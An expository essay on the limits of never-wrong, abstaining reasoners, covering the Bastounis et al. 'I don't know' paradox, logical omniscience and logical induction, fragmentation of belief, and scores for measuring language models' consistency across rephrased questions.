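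Bastounis and colleagues address this in part V of the paradox with the example of a patient who needs a dose of 0.2 from two treatments in the shortest total time. One treatment delivers the drug at a rate of exactly ½ and the other at a fraction no larger than ½. The wording describes each rate by code that, given a number n, returns a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of the rate. The best plan is to use the faster treatment alone for 0.4 units of time or, if the rates are equal, to split the 0.4 between the two in any way.

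### Refine or give up

The following program never gives a wrong answer:

1. Start with n = 1 and run both pieces of code on n.
2. Subtract the second result from the first. Each result is off by at most 1/2ⁿ, so the difference is off by at most 2/2ⁿ.
3. If the difference is above 2/2ⁿ, the first rate must be larger, so answer "0.4 of the first treatment". If it is below −2/2ⁿ, answer "0.4 of the second".
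4. Otherwise, increase n by 1 and repeat. On reaching a limit set in advance, reply "I don't know".

Suppose the rates are 0.5 and 0.49. If both pieces of code return exact values, the difference is always 0.01, and the program answers in round 8, when 2/2ⁿ falls below that, to about 0.008. Less accurate code can delay the answer until round 9 at the latest. If the rates differ by one billionth, the program needs at most 32 rounds. The two fractions that decide the answer also serve as a certificate, because they prove which rate is larger.

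According to Part V, a program of this kind, given any wording and a budget, either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or abstains. If the problem has only one solution, the program answers every wording of it once the budget is large enough, and never withdraws the answer as the budget grows further. Only the problem in which both rates are ½ has several solutions, and the program abstains on every wording of it.

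This is the problem the program could not get wrong, because "0.4 of the first" and "0.4 of the second" are both correct when the rates are equal. It still abstains because it cannot tell equal rates from rates whose difference is too small to have shown up yet.

### A line that a program can approach from one side

No program without a budget can always halt, answer whenever the rates differ and abstain only when they are equal. If one existed, we could replace each "I don't know" with "0.4 of the first treatment", which is correct when the rates are equal. The new program would always halt and be correct on every wording, which is impossible. To make it fail, write code for both rates that starts by returning ½ while running the program on this same wording in the background. Once the program answers, the code lowers one of the rates, choosing the one that makes the answer wrong, by too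 little to contradict the values already returned.

For the same reason, a program that is never wrong can't answer every wording, however much its budget grows. Otherwise, one could answer every wording correctly by raising the budget until the program answered. The program must leave infinitely many wordings unanswered, since a table could supply the answers to any finite number of them. There is also no best such program, because one can always improve it by adding a table entry for another unanswered wording.

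No program can decide for every wording whether the rates are equal, but the refinement method can detect when they differ. For a given wording, let the value at round n be 1 if the method has found an answer by then and 0 if it hasn't. If the rates differ, the values start at 0 and eventually change to 1 for good. If the rates are equal, the values stay at 0 forever. A 0 at round n therefore doesn't show that the rates are equal, because a later value may be 1. A yes-or-no problem is called semi-decidable, or Sigma-1, if some program produces values like these, which settle on 1 when the answer is yes and stay at 0 when it is no.

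Bastounis and colleagues call the division between the wordings that a program eventually answers and those on which it always abstains its "I don't know" function. They prove that a never-wrong program with a budget can have a given division exactly when two conditions hold:

- the problem "Is this wording on the answerable side?" is in Sigma-1;
- some program correctly answers every wording on that side.

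A program built from these conditions runs the Sigma-1 test for as many rounds as the budget allows. If the test has reached 1 by then, the program runs the answering program, and otherwise it abstains. Without a budget, the first condition is stricter and requires the problem to be decidable.

### Checking the answers afterwards

Part III of the paradox shows that it also doesn't work to let a program answer everything and have a second program flag its mistakes. Suppose the first program always gives plausible answers, meaning answers that would be close to correct for some pair of rates. Then any checker that always halts gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many wordings, even if it also receives a correct solution to the problem. For example, if that solution is "0.4 of the first" and the program answered "0.4 of the second", the program is right if the rates are equal and wrong otherwise,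 so the checker still has to determine whether the rates are equal, which was the original difficulty.

The proof builds a wording on which a given checker fails. The code for both rates starts by returning ½, while in the background it runs the program and the checker on this same wording. What it does next depends on the verdict:

- If the checker reports a mistake, both rates stay at ½. Every plausible answer is then correct, so the verdict is false.
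- If the checker approves an answer close to "0.4 of the second", the code lowers the second rate slightly, which makes the answer wrong.
- If it approves any other answer, the code lowers the first rate slightly, so that only "0.4 of the second" would have been correct.

The change is so small that the values already returned are still accurate enough. If everything is written in MATLAB, the resulting wording is at most 4,400 characters longer than the program and the checker combined.

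Random choices do not help either. A checker that answers by tossing a coin is right with probability ½ on every wording, and according to part III, no checker can be right with a probability above ½ on every wording. If one could, an ordinary program could run it on longer and longer sequences of coin tosses until the total probability of one verdict passed ½. Only the correct verdict can pass ½, and it eventually must, so this program would be a checker that is always right, which cannot exist.

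Hansen (2026), one of the paper's authors, presented this result in a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. Hansen argues in the abstract that an AI more intelligent than humans must compute an "indeterminacy function", which determines when it is correct and when it cannot answer with full confidence, and that an AI that is more than 50% sure can rewrite itself to become 100% certain. The abstract of a talk by Bastounis at Imperial College London is nearly identical. The indeterminacy function appears to be the "I don't know" function under a new name. Any program that never errs has one automatically, because it answers some wordings and abstains on the others. The claim about rewriting holds only if the program's coin tosses lead to the right verdict more than half the time on every wording, which is not what people usually mean by being 95% sure.

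### Confidence on average

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain. Calibration describes many days taken together, whereas part III is about the probability of a correct verdict on each wording separately. If a program answers 95% of questions correctly, a checker that approves all its answers is also right 95% of the time, but its probability of being right is zero on each of the remaining questions.

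The treatment problem shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a coin toss decides which treatment has rate ½, and the other rate is a random decimal with 100 digits between 0.25 and 0.5. Twenty rounds of refinement always settle the question if the rates differ by more than 4/2²⁰, or about 0.000004. The difference is smaller than this in fewer than 2 cases in 100,000. A program could therefore guess whenever it would otherwise abstain, and report 99.998% confidence in every answer. Even if all its guesses were wrong, that figure would be within 0.002 percentage points of its actual accuracy. Part III still guarantees that there are wordings on which no checker can reliably catch the program's mistakes, but they would hardly ever come up in this sample.

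Language models that abstain usually do so based on estimated confidence, for example by answering only when their estimated chance of being right is above some threshold. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes this confidence from the theorem's function, which nobody can measure directly, and notes that Bastounis and colleagues never claim that practical methods of abstention compute that function. A calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure may still be wrong on up to a tenth of the questions it answers, while the theorem's program is never wrong.

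Ravikumar nevertheless uses the theorem to argue for changing how researchers score language models. On a test with four choices per question, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model always does better by guessing. If the test deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses half a point on average, and answering raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. On a 2025 test that scored answers this way, three of 36 models finished above zero. Ravikumar also cites a finding that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, although that average comes from only two pairs of models.

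The case for new scoring rules is sound, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. Rewarding guesses would encourage guessing even if a program could decide every question on the test. Ravikumar accepts that current models lack the consistency the theorem assumes, and uses the theorem as one of three separate lines of evidence.

### Does abstention depend on the wording?

A program that is never wrong can still treat equivalent wordings differently, by answering one and replying "I don't know" to another. Bastounis and colleagues' definition of a consistent reasoner allows this. It requires a program that is correct on one wording to either be correct or reply "I don't know" on every equivalent wording. Any program that always halts and is never wrong meets this condition, so calling it a consistent reasoner adds no information. Full invariance would require it to answer every wording of a problem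 or none of them.

A time limit breaks full invariance. One piece of code for 0.49 might return its value at once, while another first counts to a billion billion. With a limit of one minute, the program answers the first wording and abstains on the second. A longer limit doesn't fix this, since someone can always write slower code.

Slow code does not affect a limit on precision, such as a maximum number of rounds, although the program may take a very long time to finish. But whether the program answers can still depend on the wording when the rates are close. With rates of 0.5 and 0.49 again and a limit of five rounds, the program abstains if the code returns exact values. If the code instead returns 0.53 and 0.46 in round 5, which is accurate enough for that round, the program answers, because the difference of 0.07 is above 2/2⁵ = 0.0625.

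The dependence disappears if unequal rates always differ by at least some known amount. For example, if every rate has at most two decimal places, unequal rates differ by at least 0.01, and nine rounds are enough for every wording. The program then abstains on all wordings of equal rates and on no others. It no longer needs to abstain even on these, because finding no difference in nine rounds proves that the rates are equal, and it can give either answer. The paradox arises only when rates can be arbitrarily close together.

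Even then, invariant abstention is possible for the treatment problem, because all its rates are fractions. A program can use an irrational cutoff, such as √2/1000, and answer only if the rates differ by more than that. The difference between two fractions is a fraction, so it never equals the cutoff, and enough refinement always shows whether it is above or below the cutoff. This program always halts, is never wrong and treats all wordings of a problem alike. A smaller cutoff lets it answer more problems, but no cutoff above zero lets it answer every problem with unequal rates.

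The method fails if the rates can be any computable real numbers, meaning any numbers that some program can approximate as closely as anyone requests. The difference may then equal the cutoff exactly, in which case refinement never ends. No other method works either. Suppose a program always halts, and whether it answers depends only on the problem and not on the wording. Suppose also that it answers for some difference p between the rates and abstains for another difference q. It could then be used to solve the halting problem:

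1. Try the program on the number halfway between p and q. Keep the half of the interval that has an answer at one end and an abstention at the other, and repeat. The intervals close in on a computable number c.
2. Suppose the program abstains at c. (If it answers there, swap "answer" and "abstain" below.) There are then numbers as close to c as we like at which it answers.
3. Given any machine M, write code that returns approximations to c while running M in the background. If M halts, the code switches to one of those nearby numbers, choosing one so close to c that all the approximations already returned are still accurate enough.
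4. Give the program a wording in which this code describes the difference between the rates. It answers if M halts and abstains if M never halts.

Suppose a program always halts and its abstention is invariant over the computable real numbers. Because no program can solve the halting problem, it must answer every problem or none. A program that answers every problem is sometimes wrong, because someone can write code that lowers a rate in response to its answer. A program that is never wrong must therefore always reply "I don't know". If the program need not halt, it can use refinement without a limit, which is invariant because it answers every wording of unequal rates and runs forever on every wording of equal ones.

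### Questions that a trusted program must miss

The unanswered wordings discussed so far may be ones that nobody can settle. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that a system that never errs must also abstain on some questions that people who trust it can settle with a short proof. The paper calls a system accurate if every answer it gives is correct, though it may abstain, and trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. A system is human-level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The paper proves that no system has all three properties.

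One of the tasks in the paper is to determine whether a given program halts on every input. Let A be the system, and let G be a program that takes two inputs, a program P and a record T of a run of A. G works as follows:

1. Check that T is a valid record of A judging P. If it isn't, stop.
2. If the record ends with the verdict that P always halts, run P on the pair (P, T) and return something different from its output.
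3. If it ends in any other way, stop.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because G runs P only when A has correctly judged that P always halts. People who trust A can therefore prove that G always halts, but A can never reach that verdict itself. If it did, some record T would show it, and when run on the pair (G, T), G would keep running itself on the same pair forever. The verdict would then be false, so A would not be accurate.

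The proof that G stops depends on the assumption that A is accurate. If A sometimes errs, G may run forever, in which case the proof's conclusion is false. The argument also does not show that people can do something no machine can. A second system that assumes A is accurate could give the right verdict on G, although the same construction would produce another program that the second system could not judge correctly. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's claim that human mathematicians can do what no machine can. They also announce a similar limit for systems that state probabilities, but they require the probability to be about right for each program separately, which is again stricter than requiring good calibration on average.

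A small change to G shows what this means for equivalent wordings. Let H be a program that contains a copy of its own code, a standard programming trick. H checks whether its input is a record of A answering that H always halts. If it is, H runs forever, and otherwise H prints 0. An accurate A can never give that answer, because the record of it would make H run forever. No such record exists, so H prints 0 on every input, just like a one-line program that only prints 0. If A answers that the one-line program always halts, it still fails to answer the question for H, which behaves in exactly the same way.

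## Whether a limited reasoner can be blamed for missing an equivalence

Every accurate system fails on some program like H, and people miss equivalences too, usually because they have lacked the time or a reason to work them out. Philosophers disagree about whether missing an equivalence is a fault. Under the standard theories of rational belief it is, however hard the equivalence is to find.

### Logical omniscience

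In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced a model of knowledge that philosophers now state in terms of possible worlds. In this model, a person knows whatever is true in every world that their information leaves open. Anything that follows from what they know is true in all those worlds, so they know that as well. Logical truths hold in every world, so everybody knows all of them, and anybody who knows one of two equivalent statements knows the other. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no actual person has it. Robert Stalnaker pointed out in 1991 that a logically omniscient agent would have no use for deductive reasoning, so the model distorts any situation in which people reason.

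Theories of probability have the same problem. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the standard rules for a person's credences c: logical truths get 1, contradictions get 0, and c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) − c(A and B). These rules force equivalent sentences to have the same credence:

1. If A and B are equivalent, "A or not-B" is a logical truth and "A and not-B" is a contradiction, so c(A) + c(not-B) = 1.
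2. "B or not-B" is a logical truth and "B and not-B" is a contradiction, so c(B) + c(not-B) = 1.
3. Therefore c(A) = c(B).

If "logical truth" includes everything that the axioms of arithmetic prove, no program can follow these rules. A program that computed such credences to within 0.25 would give every provable sentence at least 0.75 and every refutable sentence at most 0.25. It would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

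The rules are also bad advice for ordinary people. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives an example. Moriarty gives Watson a hard logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson solves it within seconds. Watson then learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. He should obviously look at it. But under the standard rules he is already certain of the answer, because it is a logical truth, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

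### The betting argument

The main argument for the standard rules treats credences as prices. Someone with credence 0.5 in a statement should regard $0.50 as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. Suppose a reasoner gives credence 0.5 to "the number of coins in this jar is even" and 0.7 to "the square of the number of coins in this jar is even", and will buy or sell bets at those prices. A bettor buys the first bet from the reasoner for $0.50 and sells the reasoner the second for $0.70. The table shows the reasoner's result for each combination of truth values.

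| Number of coins | Its square | Reasoner's result |
|---|---|---|
| even | even | −$0.20 |
| odd | odd | −$0.20 |
| even | odd | −$1.20 |
| odd | even | +$0.80 |

Only the cases in the first two rows can happen, because a whole number is even exactly when its square is. The reasoner therefore loses 20 cents however many coins there are. Ramsey had this kind of sure loss in mind when he wrote about a cunning better.

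A second argument is about accuracy rather than betting. One common way to measure the inaccuracy of a credence is to square its distance from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false. If the number of coins is even, credences of 0.5 and 0.7 in the two statements have a total inaccuracy of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. If it is odd, the total is 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74. Someone with credence 0.6 in both statements would have a lower total in each case, 0.32 and 0.72.

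### What the reasoner has ruled out

To plan this bet, the bettor must know that the two statements are equivalent. Without knowing this, a bettor might make the same pair of trades by luck, but couldn't tell that they guarantee a profit. A bettor who does know is exploiting better information, like one who has secretly counted the coins in a jar. The coin counter's advantage doesn't show that a rational person must always know how many coins are in a jar.

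The philosopher Ian Hacking developed this objection in 1967, and Pettigrew builds on his work. Both arguments for the standard rules rely on the principle that a choice is irrational if some alternative is better in every possible world, so their conclusions depend on which worlds count. If only the actual world counted, every choice that turned out badly would be irrational. Counting all worlds that are possible given the true nature of things is still too harsh. The civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, and someone who doesn't know this can reasonably bet as if they were two men. Hacking proposes counting every world that the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means, and he calls these worlds personally possible.

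A reasoner who has never thought about squares has not ruled out the last row of the table, where the two bets make a profit of 80 cents. As far as the reasoner can tell, the loss is not certain, so the credences 0.5 and 0.7 are permissible. The same defense applies to Pierre, who has not ruled out worlds in which Londres and London are different cities.

Once the reasoner proves that a number is even exactly when its square is, the last two rows drop out and the credences must match. Pettigrew extends Hacking's proposal to determine the new credences. The reasoner first divides a probability of 1 among the four rows, so that the rows with an even number add up to 0.5 and those with an even square to 0.7. After the proof, the reasoner deletes the last two rows and scales up the others to total 1. If the two statements had seemed independent, the first row would have 0.35 and the second 0.15,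 and both credences would become 0.35/0.50 = 0.7. Other divisions give any value from 0.625 to 1. This rules out splitting the difference at 0.6, even though that would be more accurate than the original pair. A bettor could guarantee a profit from someone who planned to adopt 0.6, by placing bets both before and after the discovery.

Personally possible worlds include logically impossible ones, which some philosophers find hard to make sense of. Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a chess player who fails to notice that a move allows the opponent an easy checkmate. He asks what situation the player had in mind where the move was safe, such as one where the opponent's bishop could not move, and finds no plausible answer. In his view, the player had all the relevant information but failed to access it.

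### The cost of working it out

If only the equivalences that a person has worked out are binding, someone who never thinks about anything seems safe from criticism. Whether that person is at fault depends partly on how much effort thinking takes. *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) quotes a 1967 passage in which the statistician Leonard Savage raised this issue. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage thought that some departures from the theory were inevitable and others even praiseworthy, but he suspected that making the theory account for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox.

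Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks what the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is. Most people would give each of the ten digits a credence of about 1/10, although simple arithmetic determines which one is right. No known method could compute that digit on any computer anyone could build. For an earlier digit that can be computed, suppose a correct answer wins $100. Guessing is free and wins $10 on average, while computing the digit wins $100, so computing it is worthwhile if it costs less than $90.

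Pettigrew uses the same calculation to say when logical ignorance deserves criticism. He relies on I. J. Good's theorem, which implies that a person should never expect free information to make their later decisions worse. When getting information means giving something up, such as time, the person should get it if the expected improvement is worth more than what they give up. A logic teacher who is unsure of "if not-(A or B), then not-A" is irrational, because she could check it in a moment. A student who has just learned truth tables may reasonably be unsure of the harder formula "if ((if p then q) then p), then p" and grow more certain as each of the four rows of its truth table comes out true.

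Under this approach, we judge each person by the time and effort a calculation takes them, so we don't need a sharp line between obvious and difficult equivalences. But estimating whether a calculation is worth doing is itself a calculation, so we would first have to estimate whether that one is worth doing, and so on without end. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this regress and accept that at some point a person must choose without considering whether to think further.

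### Ought implies can

A more general defence of limited reasoners appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can":

1. A reasoner is required to do something only if it can do it.
2. No finite reasoner can give matching answers to all equivalent wordings.
3. So no finite reasoner is required to give matching answers to all equivalent wordings.

The second premise is false for fractions, because a program can reduce them to lowest terms. It is also false for any reasoner that gives every question the same answer. It is true for provable equivalence in arithmetic if the reasoner must answer every question and can't give them all the same answer.

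Even where both premises hold, the conclusion excuses fewer failures than it seems to. A doctor who can't see every patient in the city may still be at fault for ignoring the one in her waiting room. Similarly, a reasoner that can't match its answers for all pairs of equivalent wordings may easily be able to do so for a particular pair. Whether it deserves blame for missing an equivalence therefore depends on how hard that equivalence was to find. A minute's thought is enough for the coins, but no one can compute the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π.

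Some philosophers reject the first premise when "required" refers to an ideal. According to Pettigrew, Declan Smithies holds that ideal rationality requires knowing every logical truth but not every ordinary fact. Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion from Good's theorem: a thinker who could reason instantly and without effort would have no excuse for leaving any reasoning undone, but would still need time or effort to look inside the jar. Such a thinker would be more powerful than any computer, since no program can determine, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is provable.

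An ideal that nobody can reach may still be useful for ranking imperfect reasoners. A reasoner's rate of incoherence compares the loss that a bettor can force on them with the size of the bets. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.7 in two equivalent statements can be made to lose 20 cents on two $1 bets. Someone with credences of 0.50 and 0.51 can be made to lose only one cent, so they are closer to the ideal. But a reasoner who is closer to this ideal may be further from the truth. If the number of coins is even, someone with credences of 0.8 and 0.9 is much more accurate than someone who gives both statements 0.5.

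We can also rank reasoners in this way without blaming the lowest-ranked ones. The ideal helps measure how far apart two answers are, while Hacking's proposal and the effort that thinking takes are more relevant to whether the reasoner should have known better.

### Prices that come together

Logical induction is a standard that a program can meet. It allows equivalent sentences to have different credences for a while, as long as the difference eventually disappears. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes it in terms of a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day the reasoner sets prices for these shares, and the prices are its credences. A separate program searches for proofs and adds the sentences it proves to a list.

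A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at the reasoner's prices. It exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. At each stage, the possible winnings and losses are those that the list of proved sentences has not yet ruled out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, states the logical induction criterion as follows:

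no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner's prices.

"Efficiently computable" can mean that the number of steps the trader takes on day n is polynomial in n. The criterion weakens the betting argument by restricting it to bettors with limited computing power and allowing any finite loss.

The main theorem is that some program satisfies the criterion. The program combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and then looks for prices at which the supertrader wouldn't trade. Such prices might not exist if a trader could switch abruptly from buying at $0.50 to selling at any higher price. The rules therefore require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change.

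Each sentence's price approaches a limit, and provably equivalent sentences have the same limit. Suppose A and B are provably equivalent, but on infinitely many days A costs at least 20 cents less than B. Once the proof is on the list, owning a share in A cancels owing a share in B. From then on, a trader could buy A and sell B whenever the gap is at least 20 cents, gaining at least that much each time without risk. Its winnings would grow without bound, so the criterion rules out such prices. The same argument works for any smaller gap and for gaps in the other direction.

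Garrabrant and colleagues also consider long lists of equivalent pairs of sentences that a program can generate quickly. They prove that the gap between the probabilities their reasoner gives the two sentences in the nth pair on day n shrinks towards zero as n grows. This holds even if finding proofs that the pairs are equivalent takes far longer than n days. A reasoner can thus learn from experience to give similar probabilities to sentences of two particular forms, before anyone has proved that a given pair is equivalent.

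But no program can calculate, for every provably equivalent pair, a day after which the gap will stay below a quarter. If one could, we could compare any sentence with "0 = 0" and "0 = 1" on a late enough day. The sentence's probability would be high if it was provable and low if it was refutable, so we could again separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible.

The criterion therefore gives no reason to blame a reasoner that assigns a probability of 0.5 to A and 0.7 to B today. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion would still satisfy it if someone replaced its probabilities for the first thousand days with any others. Matching probabilities today would not show that a reasoner satisfies it, either. "Logical Induction" proves that a limited reasoner can improve on every pair in the long run, but gives no deadline for any of them. The program that Garrabrant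 and colleagues construct is also far too slow for practical use.

### When access depends on the question

A different approach starts from the fact that people often have the information they need but can't bring it to mind. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. But if someone asks him for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't remember it. The same fact answers both questions, so saying simply that Jack believes it, or that he doesn't, would wrongly predict his response to one of them.

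Elga and Rayo instead describe a person by an access table, which lists the information available in each situation. Jack's table has these two rows:

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Jack hears a name and must give the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Jack hears an apartment and must give the name | Nothing relevant |

In the full theory, each row contains credences over possible worlds that obey the laws of probability. A rational person chooses whatever is best according to the row for their current situation. The credences may differ from row to row, which is why Elga and Rayo call such a mind fragmented.

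They also argue against using a single set of credences. It would be irrational for Watson to have more credence in "it is sunny and windy" than in "it is sunny", so he should respect at least the obvious logical connections. But a long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps. If obviously equivalent sentences must have the same credence, then the first and last sentences in a chain of 100 such steps must also have the same credence, even if nobody could see at a glance that they are equivalent. A single set of credences therefore can't respect every obvious equivalence without respecting many that are far from obvious.

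This is also a problem for Hacking's proposal. Someone might check all 100 steps on separate occasions without putting them together. On one reading, they have ruled out every world in which the first and last sentences differ, so their credences in the two must match. Pettigrew replies that a person can't rule out all such worlds without realising it. But people who have checked every step of a proof sometimes fail to notice what the steps together prove.

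Fragmentation solves the problem by spreading the obvious steps over different rows. Elga and Rayo require only that a person respect the ordinary meanings of "and", "or" and "not" as they apply to the sentences the person is attending to at the time. To see how this works, suppose that one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

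((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

Watson understands every symbol, but at first he attends only to the sentence as a whole and thinks that it might be true. Suppose his credence is 0.1. The bet is then worth £10 to him on average and looks like a bargain. He decides to think it over:

1. He attends to the first part and sees that "(S and not-W) or S" is true exactly when S is.
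2. He attends to the last part and sees that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is.
3. He puts these together with the middle part. The sentence requires sun and wind, but not both, so it can't be true.

Each step makes new information available, and in Elga and Rayo's model that information updates every row of his table. His credence falls to 0 and he declines the bet.

Moriarty's sentence is equivalent to "it is sunny and it is not sunny", because neither can be true. Watson would have immediately refused a bet on the short wording. Before he thought Moriarty's sentence over, his credence was 0.1 in that sentence and 0 in the short wording, but Elga and Rayo's rule did not require the two to match. The rule required him to recognise the contradiction in the short wording if he attended to its parts, but not to find the one in Moriarty's sentence at a glance.

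Watson could still have been at fault for not stopping to think. With a credence of 0.1, accepting the bet immediately has an expected profit of £5. If he believes a minute's thought will establish whether the sentence is true, he can expect to win £95 a tenth of the time and lose nothing otherwise, for an average of £9.50. Thinking is therefore worth £4.50 to him, and if a minute of his time is worth less than that, accepting immediately is a mistake by his own standards.

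Under fragmentation, a reasoner can answer two equivalent wordings differently without being irrational, if recognising the equivalence takes several steps and neither wording brings those steps to mind. The reasoner is no longer excused once it has attended to those steps. Elga and Rayo apply the same idea to Frege, who fully understood his own system of logic but did not realise it contained a contradiction. The crucial case became available to him only when Bertrand Russell pointed it out in a letter of 1902.

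The theory could become too forgiving if every wording had its own row in the access table, because any inconsistency would then be excusable. Elga and Rayo respond that a table with too many rows merely lists the person's reactions and explains nothing. The rows should be detailed enough to predict what the person does, but general enough to reveal a pattern. They give no exact rule for how detailed the rows should be, so in hard cases two people could draw up different tables and disagree about whether the reasoner was at fault.

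In other respects the model is too strict. In Sinan Dogramaci's example of a card drawn from a shuffled deck, a player who attends to "it is an ace" and "it is a heart" must immediately give "it is an ace or a heart" a credence of exactly 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52. Elga and Rayo accept that this is more than we would expect of most players. The assumption that each new insight reaches every row is also unrealistic, since someone like Jack may remember a fact in one situation and forget it in the next. In *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), the philosopher Andy Egan suggests grading reasoners by how widely an insight spreads, instead of passing only those in whom it spreads everywhere. On that scale, someone who works out that two wordings are equivalent but later answers them differently in an unfamiliar setting does worse than someone who remembers the equivalence, but better than someone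 who never worked it out.

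## How consistency under rephrasing is measured

Grading reasoners as Egan suggests requires measuring how often they treat equivalent wordings alike. Researchers can test a language model by asking it each question in several wordings and comparing the answers. The result depends on who writes the wordings, which answers count as matching and which score the researchers compute.

### A test from start to finish

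Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models as follows:

1. They drew questions from four public collections, two about facts and two of mathematics problems.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrote each question several times. Each request included a hint, such as to reorder the clauses or to sound casual.
3. They discarded near-copies, meaning rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original.
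4. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each remaining rewrite asked for the same thing, and a smaller model checked whether each text implied the other. A rewrite had to pass both checks.
5. The model under test answered every wording. It always picked the most probable next piece of text, so that chance would not affect its answers.
6. On factual questions, four models labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On mathematics problems, a program treated different forms of a number, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer.
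7. They computed several scores from the results.

A test of invariance has to compare the answers themselves, but this test compares the labels in step 6. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in reply to one wording and Melbourne in reply to another, both answers get the label "incorrect" and the test counts them as matching. The factual part of the test therefore measures whether a model is right on all wordings or wrong on all of them, which is close to consistent reasoning.

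### What the scores measure

Suppose a model answers k wordings of one question and gives answer a to nₐ of them. The first three scores below measure agreement among the answers, and the last also requires the right answer. Researchers average each score over all questions.

- Pairwise agreement is the sum of nₐ(nₐ − 1) over all answers a, divided by k(k − 1).
- Mode share is the largest nₐ divided by k.
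- "All alike" is 1 if all k answers match and 0 otherwise.
- "All right" is 1 if all k answers are correct and 0 otherwise.

If a model answers "yes" to three of five wordings and "no" to the other two, pairwise agreement (the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer) is 40%, because 4 of the 10 pairs match. Faghih and colleagues' version also pairs each wording with itself, which raises the figure to 52%. Mode share, the share of wordings that get the most common answer, is 60%. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) and *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) both use mode share, which can't fall below 50% on yes-or-no questions.

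Other scores start from the model's accuracy on each style of wording, such as formal or casual. If Aⱼ is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly in style j, then

best-minus-worst accuracy = largest Aⱼ − smallest Aⱼ,

worst-wording accuracy = smallest Aⱼ.

Some researchers instead score each question by its own worst wording. This gives the "all right" score, which can be much lower than the smallest Aⱼ.

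Answers can also agree by chance. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement between two wordings, and Pₑ is the agreement to expect if the answers were unrelated but each remained as common as before. *The ICL Consistency Test* (2023) uses kappa to compare one model's answers under different prompts.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and its errors are independent from one wording to the next. With two wordings, it is right on both 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and wrong on both 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so its answers agree 68% of the time. With five wordings, it is right on all of them 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. The table compares this model with one that always gets the same 20% of questions wrong, and with a system that always says "yes". Half of the correct answers are "yes", and the first two models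 are wrong equally often whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no".

| Score | Independent errors | Same errors on every wording | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Pairwise agreement | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| All five alike | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| All five right | 33% | 80% | 50% |
| Best-minus-worst accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 1 | undefined |

Accuracy and best-minus-worst accuracy can't distinguish the first two models, although one of them changes its answers constantly. Agreement can't distinguish a model that is right 80% of the time from a system that ignores the question. Kappa is undefined for that system because its expected agreement is 100%, which makes the formula divide zero by zero.

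*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a different correction, based on the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) applies this correction to one model answering in different languages. The model with independent errors scores 0 because its two sets of answers, each 80% accurate, agree 68% of the time, as expected from their accuracy. The system that always says "yes" still scores a perfect 1, so accuracy needs to be reported as well.

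A report should therefore give accuracy, pairwise agreement and the share of questions that the model gets right on all wordings. For two wordings of a yes-or-no question, any two of these determine the third, because

both right = average accuracy − half the disagreement rate.

In the example, this is 80% − 16% = 64%. The formula fails when there are more than two possible answers, since two wrong answers can then differ. The report should also state the number of wordings, because the "all right" score for the same model with independent errors falls from 64% with two wordings to 33% with five and 11% with ten. Best-minus-worst accuracy is also useful because it can reveal a style of wording that causes errors on many questions.

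### Wording and sampling noise

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same wording of a question. The model with independent errors might have an 80% chance of answering correctly on each run, however the question is worded. Two runs would then agree 68% of the time, whether the wording was the same or different, so rephrasing would have no effect.

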